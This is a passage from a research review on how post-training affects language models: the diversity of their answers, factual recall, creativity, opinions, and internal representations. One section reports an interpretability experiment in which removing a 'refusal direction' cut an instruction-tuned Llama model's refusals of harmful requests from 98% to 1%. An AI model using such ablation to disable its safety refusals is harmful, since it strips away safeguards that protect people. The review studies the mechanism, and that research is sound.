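If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If it makes one claim 70% of the time and three others 10% of the time each, its diversity is about 2.6, meaning that its output is as varied as an even mixture of 2.6 claims. In the festival data, 70% of passages give 1901, 20% give 1910 and 10% give no year, so the diversity is 2.2. A system that always gives the same answer has a diversity of 1, whether the answer is true, false or "I don't know".

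A model's answers can be as diverse as its data but distributed differently. If the model gave 1901 in 10% of its answers, 1910 in 20% and no year in 70%, its diversity would still be 2.2, but its total variation distance from the data would be 0.6. A model that gave each of the three answers a third of the time would have a diversity of 3, so its answers would be more varied than the data and also unfaithful to them.

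Losing variety can also be an improvement. Suppose a base model, asked to name a city on the Danube, answers Vienna, Budapest, Belgrade, Prague and Milan equally often. Its diversity is 5 over all answers and 3 over the correct ones, since Prague and Milan are wrong. If post-training makes it always answer Vienna, diversity falls by 4 overall and by 2 among correct answers, so half of the loss remains when we exclude the errors.

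### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion weights. Its developers published the model at each stage of three kinds of post-training. The Think models learned to reason before answering, through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models went through the same three stages but answer directly, and their fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources. The developers made the RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

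The researchers took prompts from 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested topics. Each model answered every prompt 16 times with the same sampling settings, and the researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows how much mean embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of the base model's diversity kept |
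|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's 38% is a net loss. Its developers started with the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62%, and further fine-tuning on broader data restored about two fifths of that loss. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep fall to its narrow data. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the frequencies of its new examples, and two related models are likely to write similar examples. However, the researchers did not vary the number of source models while keeping everything else the same.

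Most of the lost variety was in meaning. On story prompts, Think used more varied wording than the base model (0.80 versus 0.23 on a measure of varied wording) but told more similar stories (a mean embedding distance of 0.20 versus 0.54). A language model judge still chose the stories from Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a user who wanted one good story would be better off with either.

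Making Think answer without reasoning first lowered its accuracy by 8 to 32 points on six sets of tasks but did not restore the variety of its answers. The narrowing therefore came from the model's weights, not from the format of its answers.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning does not always remove much variety, but these models were also less accurate. They solved 50–61% of the school-level mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, so some of the variety they kept was errors. The effect also depends on the starting model. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage of Instruct removed 37% of the base model's diversity. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) similarly found that training an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with GRPO lowered its embedding diversity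 by between a quarter and a half on all six sets of mathematics problems.

A model that gives less varied answers may still use its remaining randomness well. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compared base and fine-tuned models while controlling for the length of their answers and the randomness of their tokens. The fine-tuned models started with less variety in meaning, but additional randomness increased that variety more than it did in base models.

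### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements on correct answers alone, for six sets of tasks with checkable answers, to find out how much of the loss came from removing errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as using a required format, 83% of the loss remained. The share was 57–64% on three sets of mathematics problems, 38% on the short programming tasks in MBPP, and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming set. The figures for code may be too low, because Think's correct programs were more alike in structure than the base model's.

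A model that gives less varied answers may still be able to solve the same problems. On GSM8K, all the models, including the base model, solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the base model solved only 56%, while Think solved 93%. Post-training mainly made success more reliable. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's attempts were nearly identical.

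On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the models converging on the misconception.

Narrowing can also make falsehoods harder to detect. A common check is to ask a question several times and treat disagreement as a warning, but it fails if the model repeats the same false answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trained models to give more varied answers. Their hallucinations then varied more between attempts, while their correct answers stayed stable, which made the hallucinations easier to find. In many cases this worked much better than sampling more randomly.

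### Training for factual accuracy

Olmo 3's developers were building generally useful models, so the study shows the effects of ordinary post-training rather than of factuality methods. No published experiment appears to have measured the variety of a model's answers before and after training with a factuality reward. In theory, a reward that treats all true answers equally, combined with a KL penalty, would preserve their relative frequencies, but training in small steps can still favour the most common answer.

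The Binary RAR experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues is the most reassuring evidence, because the average number of correct claims per biography hardly changed. But that average doesn't measure how much the claims vary between biographies. Suppose a model can state 20 true facts about a person, and each biography contains nine of them. Ten biographies might together cover all 20 facts before training but repeat the same nine afterward. The average would be the same, but users would no longer see the other eleven. Researchers could detect this by pooling the correct claims from many biographies of the same person and counting the distinct ones.

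*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* tracked entropy, the randomness of the model's next-token choices, while training a base model with 14 billion weights. Entropy fell quickly and then levelled off. This is only a partial measure of range, because the fall might reflect fewer claims or only fewer ways of wording them. The reward also covered general quality, format and length, so the fall may have little to do with factuality.

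That reward shows how variety between answers can decrease while each answer becomes more complete. To build the checklist for a question, the researchers sampled eight answers from the base model, collected the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removed duplicates and unimportant items. They then rewarded the model for covering the list in a single answer. During training, the share of the list covered by an answer rose from about 40% to 75%, and the average answer grew from about 100 tokens to 700. Facts that the base model had spread over several answers now appeared together in one. This might lower a measure of differences between answers, even though each user received more of the model's knowledge. Unimportant facts were not on the list, so the reward did little to keep them in the answers.

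Supervised training for factuality can make answers much shorter. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers had models write texts, removed claims that the models' internal activity suggested were false, and trained the models on the rest. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the average number of claims fell from 63.1 to 10.5, which implies a drop from about 19 supported claims to about eight. The researchers had limited the length of the training texts to compare filters fairly, and this limit probably caused much of the drop.

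### Variety in claims about the world

In a study they revised in 2026, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted the different claims that 27 models made about 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Ask each model about each topic with 200 differently worded prompts, such as a request for an essay.
2. Use another language model to split the responses into claims, which came to 70 million in total.
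3. Group claims together if each implies the other.
4. Reduce the samples to the same estimated coverage, and calculate their Hill–Shannon diversity.

Coverage is the share of a model's possible claims, weighted by their probability, that has already appeared in the sample. The researchers estimated it from the number of claims that appear only once, much as the monofact rate estimates missing mass. If 100 of 1,000 sampled claims appear only once, coverage is about 90%. A model with more varied output has lower coverage after the same number of claims, so comparing samples of equal size would underestimate its diversity.

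The models had an average diversity of about 940 when answering from their weights and about 1,596 with RAG. The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. The true gap between the two is probably larger, because the search results had lower coverage than the models' output.

Newer models generally made more diverse claims than older ones in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in the Qwen family. Large models made less diverse claims than small ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and therefore concentrate on fewer claims. But the diversity measure also includes false claims, so hallucination might explain some of the small models' advantage.

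Across topics from 12 countries and a set of general topics, the gain from RAG was greater where the search results were more varied, with a correlation of 0.73. The general topics and those about the United States gained the most. The researchers searched from the US, which may have limited the results about other countries. They also shuffled the relevant passages, so different prompts came with different text. A product that gives every user the same page would probably gain less.

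Retrieval replaces some of a model's usual claims with claims from pages that a search engine returns, so it also doesn't bring the model's claims closer to the frequencies in its training data. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if language models come to write most of those pages.

These results and the losses in Olmo 3 can both hold because the studies made different comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues compared post-trained models with their base model, whereas Wright and colleagues compared post-trained models with one another and tested no base models. If a base model had a diversity score of 100, an early chat model 30 and a recent one 50, post-training would have reduced diversity in both chat models, even though the recent one was more diverse than the early one.

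They also measured different things. The Olmo study asked the same question 16 times, while the claim study used 200 different prompts. A model could give nearly the same answer whenever a user asks for an essay on democracy, but make quite different claims when another user asks for a list of democracy's weaknesses. Two essays with different details can also have similar embeddings, so their claims may differ much more than their measured meaning does.

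### Answers that appear only on request

A model may be able to state many facts that it rarely offers. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked recent models to write about a well-known member of a profession. In ten attempts at the same prompt, the models named an average of 1.9 to 4 different people who fitted it. Even in 100 attempts, they named only about 6% of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, and most often chose Einstein. When the researchers asked for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the models repeatedly gave Euclid's, although mathematicians know at least 200 proofs.

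The models named more people when the researchers asked for alternatives in later messages, requested several answers at once, or excluded the names already given. Some of the missing variety was therefore still in the weights. In the most extreme case, a model named only 1% as many people by default as it did when the researchers repeatedly excluded its earlier answers.

Asking for more answers also produced more errors. When the researchers asked for another name, the models failed to give a new valid one in 22% of rounds, usually because they repeated an excluded name. For Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid. Kirsten and colleagues did not compare the models with their base versions, so the results do not show how much post-training contributed to the narrowness. However, the results show that measuring only default answers can greatly underestimate content fidelity. A fair test of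 whether a factuality method has removed a fact should include requests for alternatives as well as for the model's usual answer.

### Creativity

Some methods reduce hallucination when a model answers, without changing its weights. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, December 2025) tested how three of these methods affect creativity. In one, Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them, and revises the draft.

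DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, compares the next-token probabilities from a network's last layer with those from an earlier one. At each step, it selects the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's. It then scores each token by

log(probability in the last layer) − log(probability in the earlier layer)

This favours tokens whose probability rises between the earlier layer and the last. Suppose the last layer gives 1901 a probability of 0.5 and 1910 a probability of 0.4, while the earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The score is 0 for 1901 and 1.39 for 1910, so 1910 becomes four times as likely as 1901. DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer, to avoid promoting absurd ones.

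The researchers separated convergent creativity (solving a problem within its constraints) from divergent creativity (producing varied or unusual ideas). They tested models with 1 to 70 billion weights on programming problems, and three of the smaller ones on stories. For programs, the divergent score was the share of techniques that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. For stories, it was the variety of short word sequences.

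Chain of Verification raised divergent creativity in most models. On the programming problems, the largest gain was about 12.5%, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while Mistral 7B changed little. On the stories, the two Llama models tested gained 5–8%. DoLa usually lowered divergent creativity, by 0.5–2.5% for programs and 2–8% for stories. Neither method had much effect on convergent creativity.

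Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the verification questions encourage a model to consider other approaches, though they did not test this explanation. They found that activity in the early layers best predicted unusual programs, so DoLa, which subtracts an early layer's predictions, may suppress such programs.

RAG changed divergent creativity by between about −5% and +3%, with no consistent direction. The researchers tested it only on programming contest problems, which were a poor match for its collection of tutorials, software documentation and code. Contest problems often present a task as a story, and a search for text resembling the story would often miss the algorithm needed to solve the problem. The result shows only that this retrieval system had little effect. A better-matched collection might help or hinder creativity.

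These scores are only distantly related to the variety in meaning that Olmo 3 lost. The story score measures wording, and the programming score goes up when a technique is unusual, even if the program doesn't work. A method could also raise both scores while making a model's answers to the same prompt more alike.

A broader comparison suggests that imaginative models need not hallucinate more. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 tasks and scored every response for imagination and hallucination. On each of the 55 tasks where scores varied enough to compare, the more imaginative models tended to hallucinate less, with a median correlation of −0.63. Part of this result comes from the scoring, because some versions of the imagination score give little credit to ideas that the prompt does not support. After the researchers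 corrected for overlap between the two scores, most of the remaining relationships were still negative. But comparing different models can't show what happens when developers reduce hallucination in one of them. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025) came closer to testing this, and found that reducing models' faulty hallucinations on open-ended scientific tasks did not necessarily make their ideas less innovative.

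### The spread of opinions

A model can reflect the opinions in its data without reflecting those of a population. If 80% of web pages about the festival support public funding but only half of the residents do, a base model that fits its data well would overstate the residents' support. Post-training could move the model closer to the residents' views or further away.

Training on human preferences can exaggerate a majority. Suppose 60% of judges prefer an answer that supports the funding and 40% prefer one that opposes it. A standard reward model would score the supporting answer higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the original model gave both answers equally often and the KL penalty had a weight β of 0.1, the optimal trained model would give the supporting answer 98% of the time. It would match the judges' 60% only if β were 1.

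In the Olmo study, variety fell especially far on questions that involve values. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, Think's mean embedding distance was 78% below the base model's. It is unclear whether Think also expressed fewer opinions. A separate check for contradictions showed that Think's answers still often disagreed with one another, while Instruct's did so less. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions came from different viewpoints or from incoherence. They also could not tell which views had disappeared.

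Wright and colleagues examined whose knowledge the models reflect. They asked models in English about topics from eight countries, then compared the claims in the answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in each country's own language. For five countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones, and no country showed a significant difference in the other direction. The claims are mostly factual, so the result is weak evidence about opinions. The preference for English articles may also come from the training data rather than from post-training.

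Better representation of groups does not guarantee a wider range of knowledge either. Kirsten and colleagues point out that a system could include something from every group and still omit most of what each group knows.

Repeated sampling can also mislead researchers about how a model handles disagreement. If a model always reports that residents are divided over the funding and explains both positions, its answers vary little, but each user sees both views. If it supports the funding in half of its answers and opposes it in the other half, it matches the residents' opinions overall, but each user sees only one side. To find out what post-training has changed, researchers could ask a model survey questions before and after post-training, compare its answers with both the training data and the population's opinions, and check separately whether individual answers mention the disagreement.

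## What changes inside the network after post-training?

Researchers can't fully determine what post-training has done to a model's stored knowledge from its answers alone, even when they force it to answer, as in the Binary RAR experiment. So they also compare a base model's internal activity with that of its post-trained versions, and alter that activity to see how the output changes.

Most of this research is on general post-training, which aims to improve instruction following, safety and other behavior as well as factual accuracy. It is therefore only indirect evidence about methods that target factual errors.

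### Where the facts are

As a network reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Activation patching replaces one hidden state with the corresponding one from a different text and measures the effect on the output. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied it to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and to two post-trained versions of each. One had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other was the developer's instruction-tuned model. The procedure was as follows:

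1. Give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and save all the hidden states.
2. Give it a false statement that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the same layer and position.
4. Ask for a verdict and calculate the logarithm of P("TRUE") / P("FALSE").

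Suppose the model gives "TRUE" a probability of 2% for the Seattle statement, which is a log-odds of −3.9. If replacing the hidden state at the city's name raises the probability to 90%, a log-odds of 2.2, then that location evidently carries information the model uses to judge the statement. Repeating the test for every layer and token shows which locations matter.

The maps hardly differed between base and post-trained models. The subject, the object and the last token mattered in all of them. On seven sets of statements, the correlation between the maps of Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions ranged from about 0.98 to 0.998, and the results for Mistral's were similar. The one clear exception was Mistral's fine-tuned version on negated Spanish translations, where the correlation was −0.08. This model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% for false statements in that set, so patching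 could change little. One of the seven sets came from the fine-tuning data, and its correlations were about 0.997 or higher for every model.

Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which makes them look somewhat more alike than they are. Even so, the values at a single location sometimes differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

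The paper also reports experiments that moved hidden states between the base and post-trained models. Hidden states from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. The post-trained networks could still use the base model's representations of facts, and had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use. The paper presents these results as heat maps, without an overall success rate.

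True-or-false statements are convenient because researchers can align them token by token, but they test whether a model recognises a fact, which is easier than recalling it. A model might accept "The festival began in 1910" and still answer 1901 when asked for the year. Some statements compared two numbers, which a model can judge without a stored fact. Most of the facts were also well known, so the test included few of the rare facts that are already hardest for models to recall.

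Averaging also hides individual losses, since a map based on 238 pairs of city statements would barely change if the model had lost ten of those facts. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary post-training leaves the general organisation of factual knowledge in place, but it does not measure how many facts the model retains. It also does not cover fine-tuning on large numbers of unfamiliar facts, which can do lasting damage to what the model already knew.

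### Truth, refusal and confidence

To find out how the models represent truth, Du and colleagues averaged the hidden states for true statements and subtracted the average for false ones, which gives a direction. For example, if each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, the direction would be (2, −1). A linear probe classifies a new statement by how far its hidden state lies along such a direction.

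The base model's direction worked almost as well in the post-trained models as their own did. When the researchers derived directions from five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth, Llama's instruction-tuned version scored 82–99% with its own direction and 81–99% with the base model's. The base model's direction also worked about as well for steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. The instruction-tuned Llama model correctly labelled "The city of Paris is in China" as false, but adding either direction made it answer "TRUE" with 94% probability.

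A model's truth direction can be stable even when its judgements are wrong. If a base model has learned the false founding year of 1901, its hidden state for that claim may well resemble its hidden states for true statements, and post-training could leave that resemblance unchanged.

The refusal direction changed much more. Du and colleagues derived it the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed it while the instruction-tuned Llama model read harmful requests and added it while the model read harmless ones.

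| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had little effect here, and the results for Gemma 2 9B were similar. Du and colleagues draw the same conclusion for a small Qwen model. But removing the base direction cut that model's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, so the size of the change varied between models. These refusals also concern safety, and a model may use a different mechanism when it declines because it lacks knowledge.

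Post-training often makes models overconfident, but changes in the entropy neurons themselves do not explain this. Entropy neurons are units in the last feed-forward layer that make the output probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token ranks first. Du and colleagues identified ten in each model from the size of their weights and their effect on the vocabulary. Each base model shared 8 to 10 of these neurons with its post-trained version, and the shared neurons had very similar weights. Other parts of the network might still activate them differently after post-training, which a comparison of weights would not detect.

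### Recognising a name

Whether a model declines to answer for lack of knowledge seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) using sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break each hidden state into a small number of directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

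Researchers asked Gemma 2 base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct details and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. They then looked for features that were active for only one group. One feature responded to LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. The features that best separated known from unknown names did so for all four kinds of name and appeared in the middle layers.

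These features came from the base model, but they also influenced the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma 2 chat model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made the model decline much less often. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

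The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which normally use that attention to retrieve details about the name. Steering could therefore interfere with recall as well as cause a refusal. The added direction was about twice as large as the hidden state, so the experiment shows what the feature can do at unusual strength. The effect of removing the feature is better evidence that the model normally relies on it.

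Gemma's developers included examples of refusals in post-training to reduce hallucination, which makes the study more relevant to factuality training than the comparison by Du and colleagues. But those examples were only part of the post-training, and the study did not isolate their effect.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using a method developed by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, the researchers replaced the model's feed-forward layers with a more interpretable network trained to imitate them, then traced how features affect one another. They found a group of features that is active by default and makes Claude decline to answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this group, so Claude answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them,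 so Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention if Claude recognises a name but has not learned the relevant fact. As a simplified example, suppose a model is asked when a festival was founded, and it declines to answer whenever a score is above zero. The score starts at 2, and recognising the festival's name lowers it by up to 5. An unfamiliar festival leaves the score at 2, so the model declines. A famous one lowers it to −3, and the model gives the year it has learned. A moderately familiar one lowers it to −1, so the model answers, and if it never learned the year, it gives a plausible guess.

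Training could prevent this hallucination by raising the starting score to 4, which would leave the moderately familiar festival with a score of 1. But the model would then also decline to answer about equally familiar festivals whose years it has learned, so users would see less of its knowledge even though no stored fact had changed.

Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and may introduce artefacts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* also doesn't compare Claude with its base model, so it doesn't show how much of the mechanism post-training created.

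*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found features associated with refusal but none that marked a confabulation. Most of the refusal features concerned tone, such as politeness or apology, and only one promoted the opening word that caused the refusal. The lack of a confabulation marker fits Anthropic's account, in which a hallucination is an ordinary answer that the model failed to suppress. But the marker may also exist and be missing from the dictionary of features.

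When a model does answer, other signals can help predict whether the answer is wrong. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature linked to undisclosed or unknown information that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Developers could use such a signal to withhold doubtful answers without retraining the model, though at this accuracy they would also withhold many correct ones.

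### Is post-training a thin layer?

The recognition features support a common view that post-training mostly adds a thin layer over abilities the base model already has. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that conclusive evidence for this view is still missing. They tested a tool for comparing models, the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If the direction has a length of b in the base model and c in the chat model, the comparison score is

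½ × [1 + (c − b) / max(b, c)]

Equal lengths give a score of 0.5. If the base direction has zero length, the score is 1, and the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

A feature can falsely appear to be new after post-training for two reasons. Standard crosscoders are trained with a penalty on long directions, which can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero if the base model uses it only weakly. The base model may also express the same concept through a different combination of features. Both errors exaggerate how much post-training has added.

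Minder and colleagues detected these errors by measuring how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's hidden states. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder had labelled 3,176 features as existing only in the chat model, and most of these were affected by one or both errors. A second crosscoder, which kept only the most active features in each batch of text and did not penalise length, labelled fewer features as new, but more of them really were specific to the chat model.

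The new features included some for false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing. Post-training therefore does more than adjust the strength of old features, although the network might compute the new features from the old ones. The comparison covered a single layer of one small model after general chat training, so it does not show whether training for factual accuracy would add similar features, or whether the new features affect access to any particular fact.

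### Facts that a model holds but does not state

A network can also contain evidence for a correct answer that it almost never gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this by scoring many possible answers to the same question and calculating

knowledge = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a linear probe of its hidden states. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities scored the correct answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

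The researchers repeated this for about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, sampling 1,000 answers to each. Across three models, the probe detected on average 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score did. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

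Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the options. Repeated sampling can therefore greatly underestimate content fidelity, at least if fidelity includes facts that a model can recognise but not produce. All three models were already instruction-tuned, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues did not test the base versions. The gap between what the models recognise and what they produce may have existed before post-training, or post-training may have widened or narrowed it.

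### Recalling more of what is stored

Letting a model reason before it answers brings out some of these facts without changing the weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. They asked each question up to 100 times and counted how often at least one answer was correct. Reasoning helped every model on both sets of questions, and in some cases it nearly doubled the share of questions Qwen could answer. Most questions needed only one fact, so breaking a problem into steps explains little of the gain.

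Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for ordinary reasoning. Using the phrase only once helped less, and repeating it too many times lowered accuracy.

The content of the reasoning mattered too, especially over many attempts. Gemini gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but answered correctly after listing the kings in order. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested this effect by extracting the facts from the model's reasoning, removing any that gave away the answer, and supplying the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than filler of a similar length.

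Related facts that a model invents can also mislead it. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions explain some of this difference, since they produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question. Choosing only reasoning with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

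Reinforcement learning can improve recall further. Ma and Hewitt (*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, to answer trivia questions without documents. An exact answer earned 1 point, and a longer response that contained the answer earned 0.5. Unlike in the internal comparisons above, they trained the model specifically to give correct facts. The table shows how often its answers contained the correct fact.

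| Test | Before training | Fine-tuned on its own correct reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Much of the gain probably came from facts already in the weights, because the test questions were not in the training set and the reward scored answers without supplying the correct ones. Recall improved far less on the obscure facts in SimpleQA, where the change was not statistically significant. The reward also gave no credit for abstaining, so the model may have started to offer guesses it would previously have withheld.

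The written reasoning reveals little about what changed. Its average length grew from only 94 to 107 tokens, and the trained model often reached the correct answer earlier without a noticeably better argument. Ma and Hewitt did not examine the network's hidden states, so their results do not show whether training made stored facts easier to retrieve or improved the model's choice among possible answers.
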